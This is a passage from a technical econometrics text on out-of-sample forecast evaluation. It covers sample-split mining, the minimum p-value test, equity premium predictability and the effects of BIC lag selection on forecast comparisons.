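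The null hypothesis is that the two models have equal expected loss at the population level. The test is two-sided because either model could be better. It is designed for an expanding window, unlike Giacomini and White's test, which concerns forecasts from estimated coefficients.

In their simulations, two models used different predictors, and both omitted a lag of the series that belonged in the true model. The table gives rejection rates at the 5% level for the cases with 400 observations. The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test uses a standard error that allows for autocorrelation.

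| | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither predictor matters (null true)** | | | |
| Diebold-Mariano | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| With added noise | 3.9% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| **Both matter equally (null true)** | | | |
| Diebold-Mariano | 6.4% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| With added noise | 5.9% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| **Only one matters (null false)** | | | |
| Diebold-Mariano | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
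| With added noise | 98.8% | 97.2% | 80.1% |

The added noise brings the false rejection rate closer to 5% in nearly every case, and the rate varies less with the initial share. At ρ = 0.75, however, there are only 100 forecasts to evaluate, and the test loses more than 12 percentage points of power. Part of the ordinary test's power advantage comes from rejecting too often when the models are different but equally good.

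The more fundamental objection is that the result can depend on the random draw. Corradi and colleagues acknowledge that if the models overlap and the null hypothesis is true, 5% of researchers analysing the same data would reject it. A researcher could also repeat the draw until the result was significant. They suggest instead using several independent draws and rejecting only if all of them give a significant result. With three draws at the 5% level, the chance of a false rejection for overlapping models falls to about 0.01%. This removes most of the arbitrariness, but it makes the test extremely conservative for such models and less able to detect small differences between models that nearly overlap.

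## US stock returns and inflation: the effect of the starting date

The critical values in the previous section are valid only if the researcher fixes R before seeing any results. In practice, researchers choose R with the whole data set available and often know which starting dates earlier studies used. Under the recursive scheme, R determines which forecasts are included in the evaluation but doesn't change the forecasts. For example, the forecast for July 1970 uses all the data up to June 1970, whether the evaluation began in 1935 or in 1970.

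Let C_t be the sum of the loss differentials from the earliest forecast through date t. If the evaluation begins after R observations, the total differential is C_T − C_R. A model that forecast unusually well for a few years benefits from those years if the evaluation starts before them, but not if it starts afterwards. Hansen and Timmermann examine how much the starting date matters for forecasts of US stock returns and inflation.

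### Stock returns, 1926 to 2010

The first application uses monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from January 1926 to December 2010, which gives 1,020 observations. The benchmark predicts that next month's return will equal the average of all past returns. Each rival model regresses the return on a constant and the previous month's value of one predictor. One predictor is the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier (BAA-rated) and safer (AAA-rated) corporate bonds. The other is the dividend yield, the past 12 months' dividends divided by the current share price.

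Hansen and Timmermann calculated MSE-F and its p-value for every initial share from 0.1 to 0.9. The first forecast therefore falls between July 1934 and mid-2002, depending on the share, and the last is always for December 2010.

For the default spread, the conclusion depends on the starting date. If the evaluation begins between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the p-values are consistently below the usual 5% or 10% thresholds. If it begins earlier or later, the test does not reject the hypothesis that the spread does not help predict returns. Much of the spread's success seems to come from the years around the first oil shock of 1973, when earlier studies also found that returns were unusually predictable. An evaluation that begins in the late 1970s leaves out those years, while one that begins in the 1930s adds two decades in which the spread did worse than the average.

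The improvement is small even at the most favourable dates. MSE-F never exceeds 2.01, which over 510 forecasts would mean that the benchmark's MSFE was only 0.4% higher than the rival's.

The dividend yield does better. MSE-F reaches 3.57, and the smallest p-value is below 0.001. The evidence is strongest at the two ends of the range of starting dates. The p-value is 0.01 if the evaluation begins in the mid-1930s and lower still if it begins in the late 1990s or later. However, the pattern is sensitive to the last few observations. In a 2011 draft with data only to 2008, Hansen and Timmermann reported a maximum of 5.27 and found predictability only for evaluations that began in the late 1990s or later. They noted that a structural break could explain this.

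### How split mining produces false positives

A researcher who tried many starting dates for the default spread could report the best one, with a p-value of 0.034, and call the result significant at the 5% level. Split mining can also be unintentional. Even if each researcher tries only one date, the profession as a whole has searched for a favourable split if the dates that gave significant results become popular.

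Hansen and Timmermann measured the effect with 10,000 simulated samples in which the extra predictors were useless. They applied the test at every initial share from 0.1 to 0.9 and counted how often at least one split gave a rejection. A 5% test rejected in 15% of the samples with one extra predictor, three times as often as it should, and in nearly 22% with five. A 10% test rejected in 26% of the samples with one extra predictor and 38% with five.

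These rates would be much higher if each split provided an independent test, but most of the evaluation samples overlap heavily. The overlap is smallest for late splits. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 removes one-ninth of the forecasts, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes half, so the test result can change much more. Searching only between 0.8 and 0.9 raises the false positive rate of a 5% test above 10%.

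The smallest p-value is most likely to come from a split between 0.8 and 0.9 if a predictor is useless, but usually comes from an earlier split if the predictor has a strong and stable effect. In the constant-mean example, the smallest p-value is very unlikely to come from a late split when the true mean is five standard errors from zero. A predictor that is significant only in a short evaluation sample at the end of the data is therefore somewhat suspect, although a real change in the economy could produce the same pattern.

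### The minimum p-value test

Hansen and Timmermann propose a test that remains valid even if the researcher has tried every split. It works as follows.

1. Choose a range of initial shares, such as 0.1 to 0.9.
2. Calculate MSE-F for every split in that range.
3. Convert each value into a p-value, using the limit distribution for that initial share.
4. Take the smallest of these p-values.
5. Compare it with a cut-off that allows for the search. To find the cut-off for a 5% test, simulate many samples in which the extra predictors are useless, record the smallest p-value in each, and take the value that only 5% of them fall below.

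If the researcher skipped step 3 and took the largest MSE-F, some splits would have more influence than others for no good reason. The p-values are easier to compare because they have the same distribution at every split.

The table gives the cut-offs for a search from 0.1 to 0.9, together with the false positive rate if the researcher makes no adjustment:

| Extra predictors | False positives from an unadjusted 5% test | Cut-off for a 10% test | Cut-off for a 5% test |
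|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 17.2% | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 0.021 | just under 0.01 |
| 4 | 21.1% | 0.020 | just under 0.01 |
| 5 | 22.0% | 0.020 | just under 0.01 |

The last three cut-offs for a 5% test differ from Hansen and Timmermann's printed value of 0.001, which appears to be an error. In their simulations with three to five useless predictors, the smallest p-value was below 0.01 in 5.3% to 5.5% of the samples, so the correct cut-off must be slightly below 0.01.

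With one extra predictor, a 5% test requires a smallest p-value below 0.013. The default spread is not significant after adjustment even at the 10% level, because its smallest p-value of 0.034 is above the cut-off of 0.029. The dividend yield is significant at the 1% level, because its smallest p-value is below the required 0.001.

The test is deliberately conservative. A researcher who chose the starting date in advance and obtained a p-value of 0.034 could validly reject the null at the 5% level, but readers usually cannot verify when the date was chosen. The test also corrects only for a search over splits, so if the researcher tried 20 predictors and reported the best one, the result would need a further correction.

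### Inflation with four common factors

In the second application, the benchmark is a two-lag autoregression for monthly US consumer price inflation. The rival adds four common factors, which are weighted averages that summarise the movements of 131 economic variables. Hansen and Timmermann used data from 1960 to 2007. They recalculated the factors as new data became available, starting with the first ten years, and varied the start of the evaluation between mid-1973 and early 2004.

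MSE-F is −23 for the earliest starting date and rises for most of the sample, ending just above zero. If the four factors were useless, MSE-F would be expected to be about −9 at ρ = 0.1, so the larger model did much worse in the early years than estimation error alone would normally explain. The factors begin at the end of 1969, so the earliest forecasts use seven coefficients estimated from less than four years of monthly data. Inflation was also turbulent in the 1970s.

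The p-values are close to one for the earliest starting dates and fall sharply once the evaluation starts after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy in 1979. They drop below 0.10 for starting dates between 1980 and 1982 and fluctuate for much of the remaining period. A researcher who started the evaluation in the 1980s could easily have concluded that the factors improve inflation forecasts, but would have found no evidence of this by starting in the mid-1970s.

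The smallest p-value is about 0.02. With four extra predictors, the adjusted cut-off at the 5% level is just under 0.01, so the result is not significant. At the 10% level the cut-off is 0.020, which is too close to the p-value to tell whether the result is significant. Hansen and Timmermann report that changing the number of lags or factors makes little difference.

Because the change in monetary policy may have altered the relationship between inflation and the factors, the analysis was repeated using only data from 1983 onward. The smallest p-value across the sample splits was 0.035, which is not significant at the 10% level after accounting for the number of splits tried. It came from an early split, unlike most false positives, but the evidence is still weak.

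### A fixed share is not a fixed date

If all researchers used the same initial share, none could search for a favourable one. In their 2011 draft, Hansen and Timmermann suggested always reporting the p-value at ρ = 0.5, alongside the result for any other split the researcher prefers. If a predictor is useless, the chance that both results are significant at the 5% level is at most about 5%, however the researcher chose the other split. As in the constant-mean example, starting the forecasts halfway through the data gives somewhat less power than starting them earlier.

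However, a fixed share does not keep the evaluation period the same. Each additional year of data moves the starting date forward by ρ years, or six months if ρ is 0.5. For monthly data beginning in January 1926, the first forecast would move as follows:

| Data end in December | Observations (T) | First forecast at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 996 | July 1967 |
| 2010 | 1,020 | July 1968 |
| 2020 | 1,140 | July 1973 |
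| 2025 | 1,200 | January 1976 |

The last row is already relevant because Amit Goyal's web page offers a widely used set of stock return predictors with data up to 2025. For the default spread in the sample that ends in 2010, an evaluation beginning in July 1968 falls within the favourable period, but there is little evidence of predictability if the evaluation begins after the mid-1970s. A researcher who updated the study and kept ρ at 0.5 might therefore reach a different conclusion partly because the oil shock had moved from the evaluation sample into the estimation sample.

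A similar problem arises when data sets begin at different dates. Hansen and Timmermann mention a 2010 study by David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou that used data for 1947 to 2005 and reported results for evaluation periods beginning in 1965, 1976 and 2000. The period beginning in 1976 covers about half of that sample. In the data from 1926 to 2010, the second half begins in July 1968. Both evaluations have an initial share of about 0.5, but only the one beginning in 1968 includes the first oil shock.

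Predictors with data histories of different lengths cause the same problem within a single study. One predictor, the share of equity in new issues, measures how much of the money companies raise comes from selling shares instead of bonds. A common version has 636 monthly values. If these end in December 2010, a comparison with ρ = 0.5 begins in July 1984, 16 years later than for the dividend yield. The predictor with the better result may have been tested on a period that was easier to forecast.

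Starting all the evaluations on the same date solves this problem but gives the models different amounts of data for estimation. With a first forecast in July 1984, ρ would be 0.5 for the shorter series and 0.69 for the longer one. The expected loss from a useless parameter would then be 0.69σ² for the shorter series and 0.37σ² for the longer one, and each test would need its own critical value. For ranking predictors, a common starting date still seems preferable to comparing them over different decades.

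### The dispute over the equity premium

Starting dates are one reason economists have long disagreed about the equity premium, the return on shares above the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. Many studies found variables that appeared to predict it. Welch and Goyal re-examined these variables in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008) and concluded that most had predicted poorly for 30 years, both in-sample and out-of-sample. They judged the models unstable and found that an investor with only the data available at the time could not have used them to time the market profitably.

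The benchmark was the historical average, as in Hansen and Timmermann's application, and the monthly models had an initial estimation sample of 20 years. But Welch and Goyal acknowledged that it was unclear how to choose the estimation and evaluation periods. They also plotted C_t, the cumulative squared errors of the historical average minus those of each model, so a reader can see the result for any starting date. If the line is higher at the end than on the chosen date, the model had the lower MSFE between those two dates.

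John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied on the following pages of the same journal. An earlier version, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, argues that predictors with significant in-sample power generally do beat the historical average once the forecaster imposes sensible restrictions. The coefficient must have the sign that economic theory implies, and the predicted equity premium must be positive. Campbell and Thompson also found that many of the usual regressions forecast poorly without these restrictions.

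The disagreement is therefore partly about which forecasts to compare. An unrestricted regression can produce absurd forecasts when its coefficients are imprecise, and few investors would act on a prediction that shares will return less than Treasury bills. The restrictions remove some of these errors, which should help most when the estimation sample is short. But the restricted forecasts no longer come from ordinary least squares, so Hansen and Timmermann's critical values do not apply to them.

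Campbell and Thompson used evaluation periods that vary across predictors too. They required at least 20 years of data for the first estimates and evaluated no forecasts from before 1927, when high-quality data on total returns begin. The evaluation periods therefore include the Great Depression for predictors with long histories but not for those with shorter ones.

More recent evidence is mostly discouraging. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 later papers and 17 original ones, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A few still performed reasonably well.

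*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an online summary by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov with data to 2020, includes both of Hansen and Timmermann's predictors. It reports the out-of-sample R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's MSFE to that of the historical average, and is negative if the model did worse. For the ratio of dividends to current prices, the in-sample t-statistic is only 0.84 and the out-of-sample R² is −0.12%. For the default spread, the figures are 0.15 and −0.11%. The dividend ratio's coefficient was almost four times as large in the first half of the sample as in the second. The minimum p-value test protects against a lucky choice of split but does not guarantee that a relationship will last.

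### Plotting and averaging over all splits

Another solution is to report every split. In *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, Kolev and Karapandza (2017) did this for 21 predictors of the equity premium, using returns for the same 1,020 months as Hansen and Timmermann. For each predictor, they plotted the out-of-sample R² and the p-value of the Clark-West test against the starting date, with initial shares from 0.05 to 0.95. Economically similar predictors tended to succeed and fail for the same starting dates. For evaluations that began between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, almost no predictor reliably beat the historical average.

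A plot does not provide a single significance test, so Kolev and Karapandza also calculated the mean and the maximum of the Clark-West statistics over all splits. The maximum is similar to the minimum p-value, since one very favourable split can be enough for a rejection. The mean requires a predictor to do well across many splits, but it gives later forecasts more weight, because the last forecasts enter every evaluation sample and the earliest enter only a few.

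They obtained p-values with a bootstrap, which creates artificial data by resampling the residuals of estimated regressions. The artificial returns do not depend on the predictor, but the predictor remains as persistent as in the real data and its surprises keep their correlation with surprises in returns. Kolev and Karapandza generated 9,999 such data sets for each predictor and counted how often the mean or maximum exceeded the actual value. The table gives four of the results:

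| Predictor | In-sample t-statistic, corrected for bias | p-value, mean over splits | p-value, maximum over splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends over current price | 1.28 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| Dividends over previous month's price | 2.51 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Default spread | 1.52 | 0.289 | 0.230 |
| Net share issuance | −2.04 | 0.466 | 0.326 |

The default spread fails again. The dividend yield passes comfortably when calculated with the previous month's price, but the result is borderline with the current price, as in Hansen and Timmermann's application.

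The difference comes from a problem that Hansen and Timmermann's test does not address. A fall in share prices both lowers the month's return and raises the ratio of dividends to current prices. The correlation between the surprises in the two series is −0.98, and the ratio changes slowly from month to month. This combination makes high test statistics more common even if the ratio has no predictive value. In the bootstrap, the 5% critical value for the maximum statistic is 2.76 when the ratio uses the current price and 2.28 when it uses the previous month's price.

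Kolev and Karapandza argue that tests based on theoretical distributions, including Hansen and Timmermann's, will therefore work poorly for many financial predictors. They support this with simulations of Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue's related tests, which rejected a true null hypothesis 10% to 13% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. They did not simulate the minimum p-value test, but the same problem probably makes the dividend yield's p-value of less than 0.001 too low.

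Testing 21 predictors also raises the chance of a false positive, so Kolev and Karapandza tested them jointly as well. The average of the predictors' mean statistics had a p-value of 0.0003, while the largest of their maximum statistics had a p-value of 0.163. The predictors as a group did better than chance would suggest, but the best single result was not unusual for a search of this size.

Kolev and Karapandza present the joint evidence as contradicting Welch and Goyal, but the two conclusions are partly compatible, because a significant Clark-West statistic does not mean that the predictor improves actual forecasts. In their plots, the ratio of dividends to current prices has a negative out-of-sample R² for most starting dates and a positive one only for a short period around 2000. An investor who used the unrestricted regression would usually have done better with the historical average,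 even though the test over all splits found some evidence of predictability.

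## US macroeconomic series: the effect of BIC lag selection

The starting date determines which forecasts a researcher scores, while the lag rule changes the forecasts. The two choices interact under BIC because it tends to select models with very few lags when the estimation sample is small. In the study of 170 US series by Marcellino and colleagues, the ranking of two forecasting methods depends on the lag rule for about a fifth of the series.

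### Direct and iterated forecasts of 170 series

Marcellino and colleagues compared direct forecasts, which use a separate regression for each horizon, with iterated forecasts, which apply a one-month model repeatedly. They made this comparison under each of their four lag rules (4 lags, 12 lags, AIC and BIC).

In theory, either method can do better. If the one-month model has too few lags, its errors carry over into every later step, whereas a direct regression finds the best fit for the forecast horizon. With the same number of lags and no estimation error, a direct forecast therefore cannot have the higher MSFE. If the one-month model has enough lags, the two methods are equally good without estimation error, and the iterated forecast does better in practice because its coefficients are estimated more precisely. Much of the theoretical literature favoured direct forecasts on the grounds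 that short autoregressions are unlikely to be correct.

The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's MSFE to the iterated forecast's, with the same lag rule for both. A ratio below one means the direct forecast has the lower MSFE.

| Lag rule | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **35 price, wage and money series** | | | | |
| 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
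| BIC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| AIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| **135 other series** | | | | |
| 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| BIC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| AIC | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For output, employment, construction, interest rates and the other series in the second group, the choice between BIC and 12 lags hardly affects the comparison. Iterated forecasts are about as good as direct forecasts at short horizons and clearly better at 24 months. For prices, wages and money, direct forecasts appear much better at 6 and 12 months when BIC selects the lags, but no different from iterated forecasts when 12 lags are used.

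When BIC selects the lags, direct forecasts are more accurate than iterated ones, mainly because the iterated ones are poor. For the price, wage and money series at the 12-month horizon, the average MSFE of the iterated BIC forecast is only 5% below that of an iterated forecast with 4 lags, while that of the direct BIC forecast is 17% below. With 12 lags, the average MSFE is about 20% below the same benchmark for both methods. The pattern holds when these series are differenced a second time, as some forecasters do.

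Adding a second variable makes BIC's problem worse. Marcellino and colleagues also drew 2,000 random pairs of series and forecast each pair with a vector autoregression, in which both variables depend on past values of both. Each extra lag adds four coefficients to this system, compared with one in a single-variable model. For prices, wages and money at 12 months, the average MSFE of the iterated forecasts was 15% higher with BIC than with 4 lags, and 21% lower with 12 lags than with 4.

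The initial share has a smaller effect on this comparison. When Marcellino and colleagues split the evaluation sample in half, direct forecasts did slightly better relative to iterated ones in the second half, when the longer estimation sample made the direct forecasts' coefficients more precise.

### Why short lags hurt iterated forecasts

Monthly inflation behaves roughly like a slow-moving trend plus a lot of noise. Suppose that its deviation from the mean, y_t, follows

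y_t = 0.95·y_{t−1} + u_t − 0.8·u_{t−1}

The correlation between consecutive months is then only 0.30 because of the noise. But the correlation falls by only 5% for each additional month between observations, because the trend persists.

An autoregression with one lag has a coefficient of 0.30. If inflation is one percentage point above its mean this month, the iterated forecasts for the next three months are 0.30, 0.09 and 0.03 points above the mean. Over 12 months these deviations add up to only 0.43 points, which implies that the high reading is almost entirely noise. In a large sample, a direct regression of the 12-month total on the current value would instead give a coefficient of about 2.76, which is correct for a forecast based only on this month's figure.

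Longer lags solve this because averaging over many months separates the trend from the noise. The equivalent autoregression has coefficients of 0.15, 0.12, 0.096, 0.077 and so on, each four-fifths of the one before, so the lags have a large combined effect even though each one contributes little.

Marcellino and colleagues found this structure when they fitted models with a moving-average term, like −0.8·u_{t−1} above, to the eight price and wage series for which direct forecasts had improved most on 4-lag iterated forecasts. The moving-average coefficient was 0.50 for intermediate materials prices and between 0.69 and 0.94 for the other seven. When it is 0.93, as for construction wages, the coefficients of the equivalent autoregression eventually shrink by only 7% per lag, so even a model with 12 lags cuts them off early.

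Information criteria work badly when there are many small coefficients. In *Lag Length Selection and the Construction of Unit Root Tests*, Ng and Perron (2001) studied tests for whether shocks have permanent effects, rather than forecasts. When a series has a large moving-average term, these tests need a long autoregression to be reliable, but AIC and BIC both tend to select a very short one. This fits the results for prices, wages and money, where iterated forecasts with a fixed 12 lags beat AIC forecasts at every horizon, though by much less than they beat BIC forecasts.

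### Rolling windows of 10 and 20 years

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, used the same 170 series but estimated their models on rolling windows of 120 or 240 months. The sample size is constant within each window length, so comparing the two lengths shows how it affects each lag rule. The table gives average MSFEs relative to the iterated AIC forecast with the 120-month window.

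| | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10-year window** | | | | |
| Iterated, AIC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Iterated, BIC | 1.009 | 1.037 | 1.053 | 1.049 |
| Direct, AIC | 1.015 | 1.018 | 1.084 | 1.208 |
| Direct, BIC | 1.009 | 1.017 | 1.077 | 1.157 |
| **20-year window** | | | | |
| Iterated, AIC | 0.962 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.994 |
| Iterated, BIC | 1.007 | 1.042 | 1.085 | 1.148 |
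| Direct, AIC | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 1.087 |
| Direct, BIC | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 1.081 |

With BIC, iterated forecasts are better at 12 and 24 months when the window is 10 years, but direct forecasts are better when it is 20 years. With AIC, iterated forecasts are better at these horizons with either window.

Surprisingly, doubling the data makes the iterated BIC forecasts worse at every horizon except three months. The larger errors again come from the price, wage and money series. Pesaran and colleagues calculated how much of each MSFE came from bias, meaning errors that do not average out over time. For those 35 series at 24 months, the squared bias of the iterated BIC forecasts rose from 0.42 times the benchmark's MSFE with the short window to 1.04 times with the long one. With AIC, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.37.

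A likely reason is that iterated forecasts from models with few lags return quickly to the average of the estimation window. For a forecast made in 1990, a 20-year window includes the high inflation of the 1970s and a 10-year window does not. A model with more lags gives more weight to recent inflation and depends less on the window's average.

BIC does badly less often than these averages suggest, because its losses are large but concentrated in a minority of series. The iterated BIC forecast beat the iterated AIC forecast for 54% of the series at three months with the 10-year window, and for 39% at 12 months with the 20-year window.

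### Why BIC adds lags as the sample grows

Under the recursive scheme, the amount of data changes from one origin to the next, and so does BIC's choice. The size of the effect is easiest to see by converting BIC's penalty into a threshold for a t-statistic. On n observations, BIC adds a lag if it reduces log(SSR/n) by more than log(n)/n. Multiplied by n, the reduction is approximately the square of the lag's t-statistic, so BIC keeps the lag if

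|t| > √(log n)

The threshold rises slowly, from 1.98 with 50 observations to 2.45 with 400. AIC's threshold is √2, or 1.41, at every sample size.

Now consider a lag that belongs in the model and has a partial autocorrelation of 0.2. This is the correlation between y_t and that lag after removing the effect of the lags in between. In the inflation example, the second lag has a partial autocorrelation of 0.21, so the case is realistic. The lag's t-statistic is approximately normal with a variance of one and a mean of 0.2·√n/√(1 − 0.04), or 0.204·√n. This mean rises much faster than the threshold. The table gives the resulting chances that each criterion keeps the lag, and the chances that it keeps a lag whose true coefficient is zero:

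| Observations (n) | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC threshold for the t-statistic | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.45 |
| Average t-statistic of the real lag | 1.44 | 2.04 | 2.89 | 4.08 |
| BIC keeps the real lag | 30% | 46% | 72% | 95% |
| AIC keeps the real lag | 51% | 73% | 93% | 99.6% |
| BIC keeps a useless lag | 4.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| AIC keeps a useless lag | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

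These figures are for a decision about one lag. A search over many lag orders is more complicated, but simulations show the same pattern. In *NAOMI*, a paper on a forecasting model for Canada's Department of Finance, Murchison (2001) generated data from a three-variable system with three lags, where each additional lag adds nine coefficients. With 50 observations, BIC selected one lag in 73% of the samples and all three in 1%. With 150, it selected two lags in 93% and three in 3%. AIC selected three lags in 26% of the smaller samples and 72% of the larger ones.

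The initial share therefore affects the specification of the models as well as the precision of their coefficients. With T = 200 and a real lag of the kind in the table, BIC omits the lag on average at just under half of the forecast origins if ρ = 0.25, about 40% if ρ = 0.5, and about a third if ρ = 0.8. The omissions also tend to cluster because consecutive estimation samples are almost the same, so a comparison that starts without the lag is likely to continue without it for many origins.

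### How an omitted lag can favour a rival

When BIC selects the lags, the benchmark autoregression can change during the comparison. It may have one lag for the first few years, then two, and perhaps briefly one again. When it has only one, a predictor in the rival model that is correlated with the omitted second lag can improve the forecasts without containing any new information.

Suppose that the true model is y_t = 0.2·y_{t−2} + u_t and that the benchmark omits the second lag. The rival model adds a predictor, observed at t−1, that has a correlation of 0.7 with y_{t−2} and no predictive power once that lag is included. The lag explains 4% of the variance of y_t, and the predictor explains 0.7² of this, or about 2%. If the researcher knew its coefficient, adding the predictor would therefore reduce the MSFE by about 2%.

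In the constant-mean example with T = 200 and ρ = 0.5, an improvement of about 1.6% was enough to reject the null at the 5% level. Estimating the coefficient reduces the average gain by about 0.7 percentage points, but the test would still reject much more often than 5% of the time. These rejections would be correct in the narrow sense that the predictor does improve on that benchmark, but it would be wrong to conclude that the predictor contains information about the series that the series' own past does not.

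Many studies also include the rival predictor whatever its t-statistic, but include the benchmark's second lag only if its t-statistic is above about two. This is an obvious concern for inflation, which has many lags with small coefficients, the kind that BIC drops. Pitarakis, for example, used BIC to choose the benchmark's lag order in an inflation application, so omitted lags could explain part of the apparent predictive value of global inflation.

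To check for this, a researcher can repeat the comparison with a benchmark that has a longer, fixed lag order, such as 12 lags for monthly data. If the rival model's advantage disappears, its predictor was probably substituting for a lag that BIC had left out of the benchmark. The researcher can also record the lag order selected at each forecast origin and plot it next to the cumulative loss differential. The rival's gains should slow once the benchmark includes the missing lag.

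### When to select the lag order

A researcher can select the lag order on the full sample, once on the initial estimation sample, or again at every origin.

Selecting the lag length on the full sample gives one model throughout, which makes the results easier to describe, but it uses future data even if the researcher estimates the coefficients recursively. In the inflation data from the Stock and Watson slides, BIC selects two lags from 172 quarters. A forecaster in mid-1983 had only 86 of those quarters and might have selected a different number. With T = 400 and R = 100, full-sample selection would include the real lag in the table in the benchmark at every origin with 95% probability, whereas BIC would have kept it only 46% of the time using the data available at the first origin.

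Selecting the lag order on the full sample leaks less future information than estimating the coefficients on it, since only the lag order depends on later data. But the full sample includes the observations to be forecast, so BIC is more likely to select a useless lag that happens to fit them well. The comparison is most misleading when the researcher uses full-sample selection for one model and not the other. Full-sample selection is easier to defend if the researcher wants to know whether a predictor has any value in the population, and makes no claim about what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

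Selecting the lags once, on the first R observations, avoids the leak and still keeps the specification fixed, but it uses the smallest sample in the exercise. If R = 50, BIC leaves out the real lag 70% of the time, and the benchmark then lacks that lag in every forecast, even if the final estimation sample has several hundred observations.

Selecting the lag order at every forecast origin, as Marcellino and colleagues did, is closest to what a forecaster would do. It lets the model grow with the data and uses no future information. However, it also changes the benchmark, as described above, and adds some noise to the forecasts when the selected order switches back and forth between two values with almost the same BIC.

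### Which observations and lag orders to compare

As the GDP example in the first section showed, models with different lag orders are not comparable if each uses all the observations it can. In *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*, Ng and Perron (2005) found in simulations that the number of observations used and two other details of the calculation affect the lag order that AIC and BIC select in finite samples. They recommend using the same number of observations for every model.

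The problem is largest at the start of a recursion. With 60 months of data and a maximum of 12 lags, a one-lag model can use 59 observations and a 12-lag model can use 48. If the first year was unusually volatile, the 12-lag model will have a smaller average squared residual simply because it leaves that year out. On a common sample, every model would use the last 48 observations. After choosing the order, the researcher can estimate the final model on all the observations it can use.

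BIC lag selection also depends on how the residual variance is estimated. Dividing SSR by n − p − 1 instead of n, as many programs do when they report a regression's standard error, raises the logarithm of the estimate by about 1/n for each coefficient. This raises BIC's effective penalty per coefficient from log n to log n + 1, on the scale of the squared t-statistic. With 50 observations, the threshold for the absolute t-statistic increases from 1.98 to 2.22, and the chance of keeping the real lag falls from 30% to 22%. Finally, the penalty can use either the total number of observations or only those in the regression. Two researchers who both report selecting the lags by BIC can therefore have different benchmarks.

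The maximum lag matters because no criterion can select a longer one. But setting it too high removes observations from the common sample and increases the chance that AIC includes useless lags. In Murchison's samples of 50 observations, AIC selected four or more lags 21% of the time, although the true number was three.

Pesaran and colleagues' results for larger models show how a low maximum lag can affect a comparison. They added up to five common factors to the autoregressions and, to keep the search manageable, allowed these models at most two lags of the series and the factors, while the univariate models could have up to 12. The factors improved forecasts for most series but did badly for prices, wages and money. With AIC and a 20-year window, the squared bias of the iterated factor forecasts for those series at 12 months was 0.68, against 0.18 for the univariate forecasts.

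The direct factor forecasts had the same limit of two lags, but their squared bias was only 0.17. This suggests that the problem came mainly from iterating a model with very few lags, and less from the factors. A comparison that allowed both models up to 12 lags of the series would show more clearly whether the factors help to forecast inflation.

### The same lags for both models or separate choices

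When the rival is an autoregression with an extra predictor, the researcher must decide whether BIC should choose each model's lags separately. At one origin, BIC might select three lags for the benchmark but only one for the rival, because the predictor already captures much of what the other two lags contribute. The benchmark then contains two lags that the rival does not, so the models are not nested at that origin.

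The tests for nested models then no longer apply, because the rival's number of extra coefficients varies across forecast origins and can be negative. Even when the predictor is useless, the two models' errors may also differ because the models have different lags.

Giving both models the same lags keeps them nested. A researcher can select the order for the benchmark at each origin, use it for the rival as well, and add the predictor. The difference between the forecasts then comes only from the predictor and its effect on the other coefficients. But if BIC omits a real lag, both models lack it, and the predictor can still act as a proxy for it. If the researcher instead selects the order for the rival, the predictor may cause BIC to leave out a lag that the benchmark needs.

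Separate selection is reasonable if the aim is to compare two complete forecasting methods. A forecaster who adopted the rival model would choose its lags with the predictor included and would have no reason to keep lags that helped only in the benchmark. But the researcher then cannot attribute the whole difference in MSFE to the predictor.

A similar issue arises in comparing direct and iterated forecasts. Marcellino and colleagues chose the iterated model's lags by how well it predicted one month ahead, and the direct model's by how well it predicted at the actual forecast horizon. This is standard practice, but it means the direct model's lags are chosen by a criterion closer to the model's purpose. They note that a forecaster could instead choose the iterated model's lags by its fit at the longer horizon, but they did not try this.

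### Overlapping errors in direct forecasts

Direct forecasts create another problem for information criteria. In a regression for the change over the next 12 months, consecutive observations of the dependent variable share 11 months, so a surprise in one month affects 12 consecutive errors. The regression therefore contains much less independent information than its number of observations suggests. AIC and BIC do not account for this overlap, so their penalties are generally too small when the predictors are persistent.

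Pesaran and colleagues derived a correction for AIC that replaces the number of coefficients in the penalty with a measure that depends on how persistent the errors and predictors are. In the simpler of their two versions, a single predictor counts as one coefficient if it is uncorrelated from month to month and as almost h coefficients if it hardly changes, where h is the forecast horizon in months. The other version estimates the correlation of the errors from the data.

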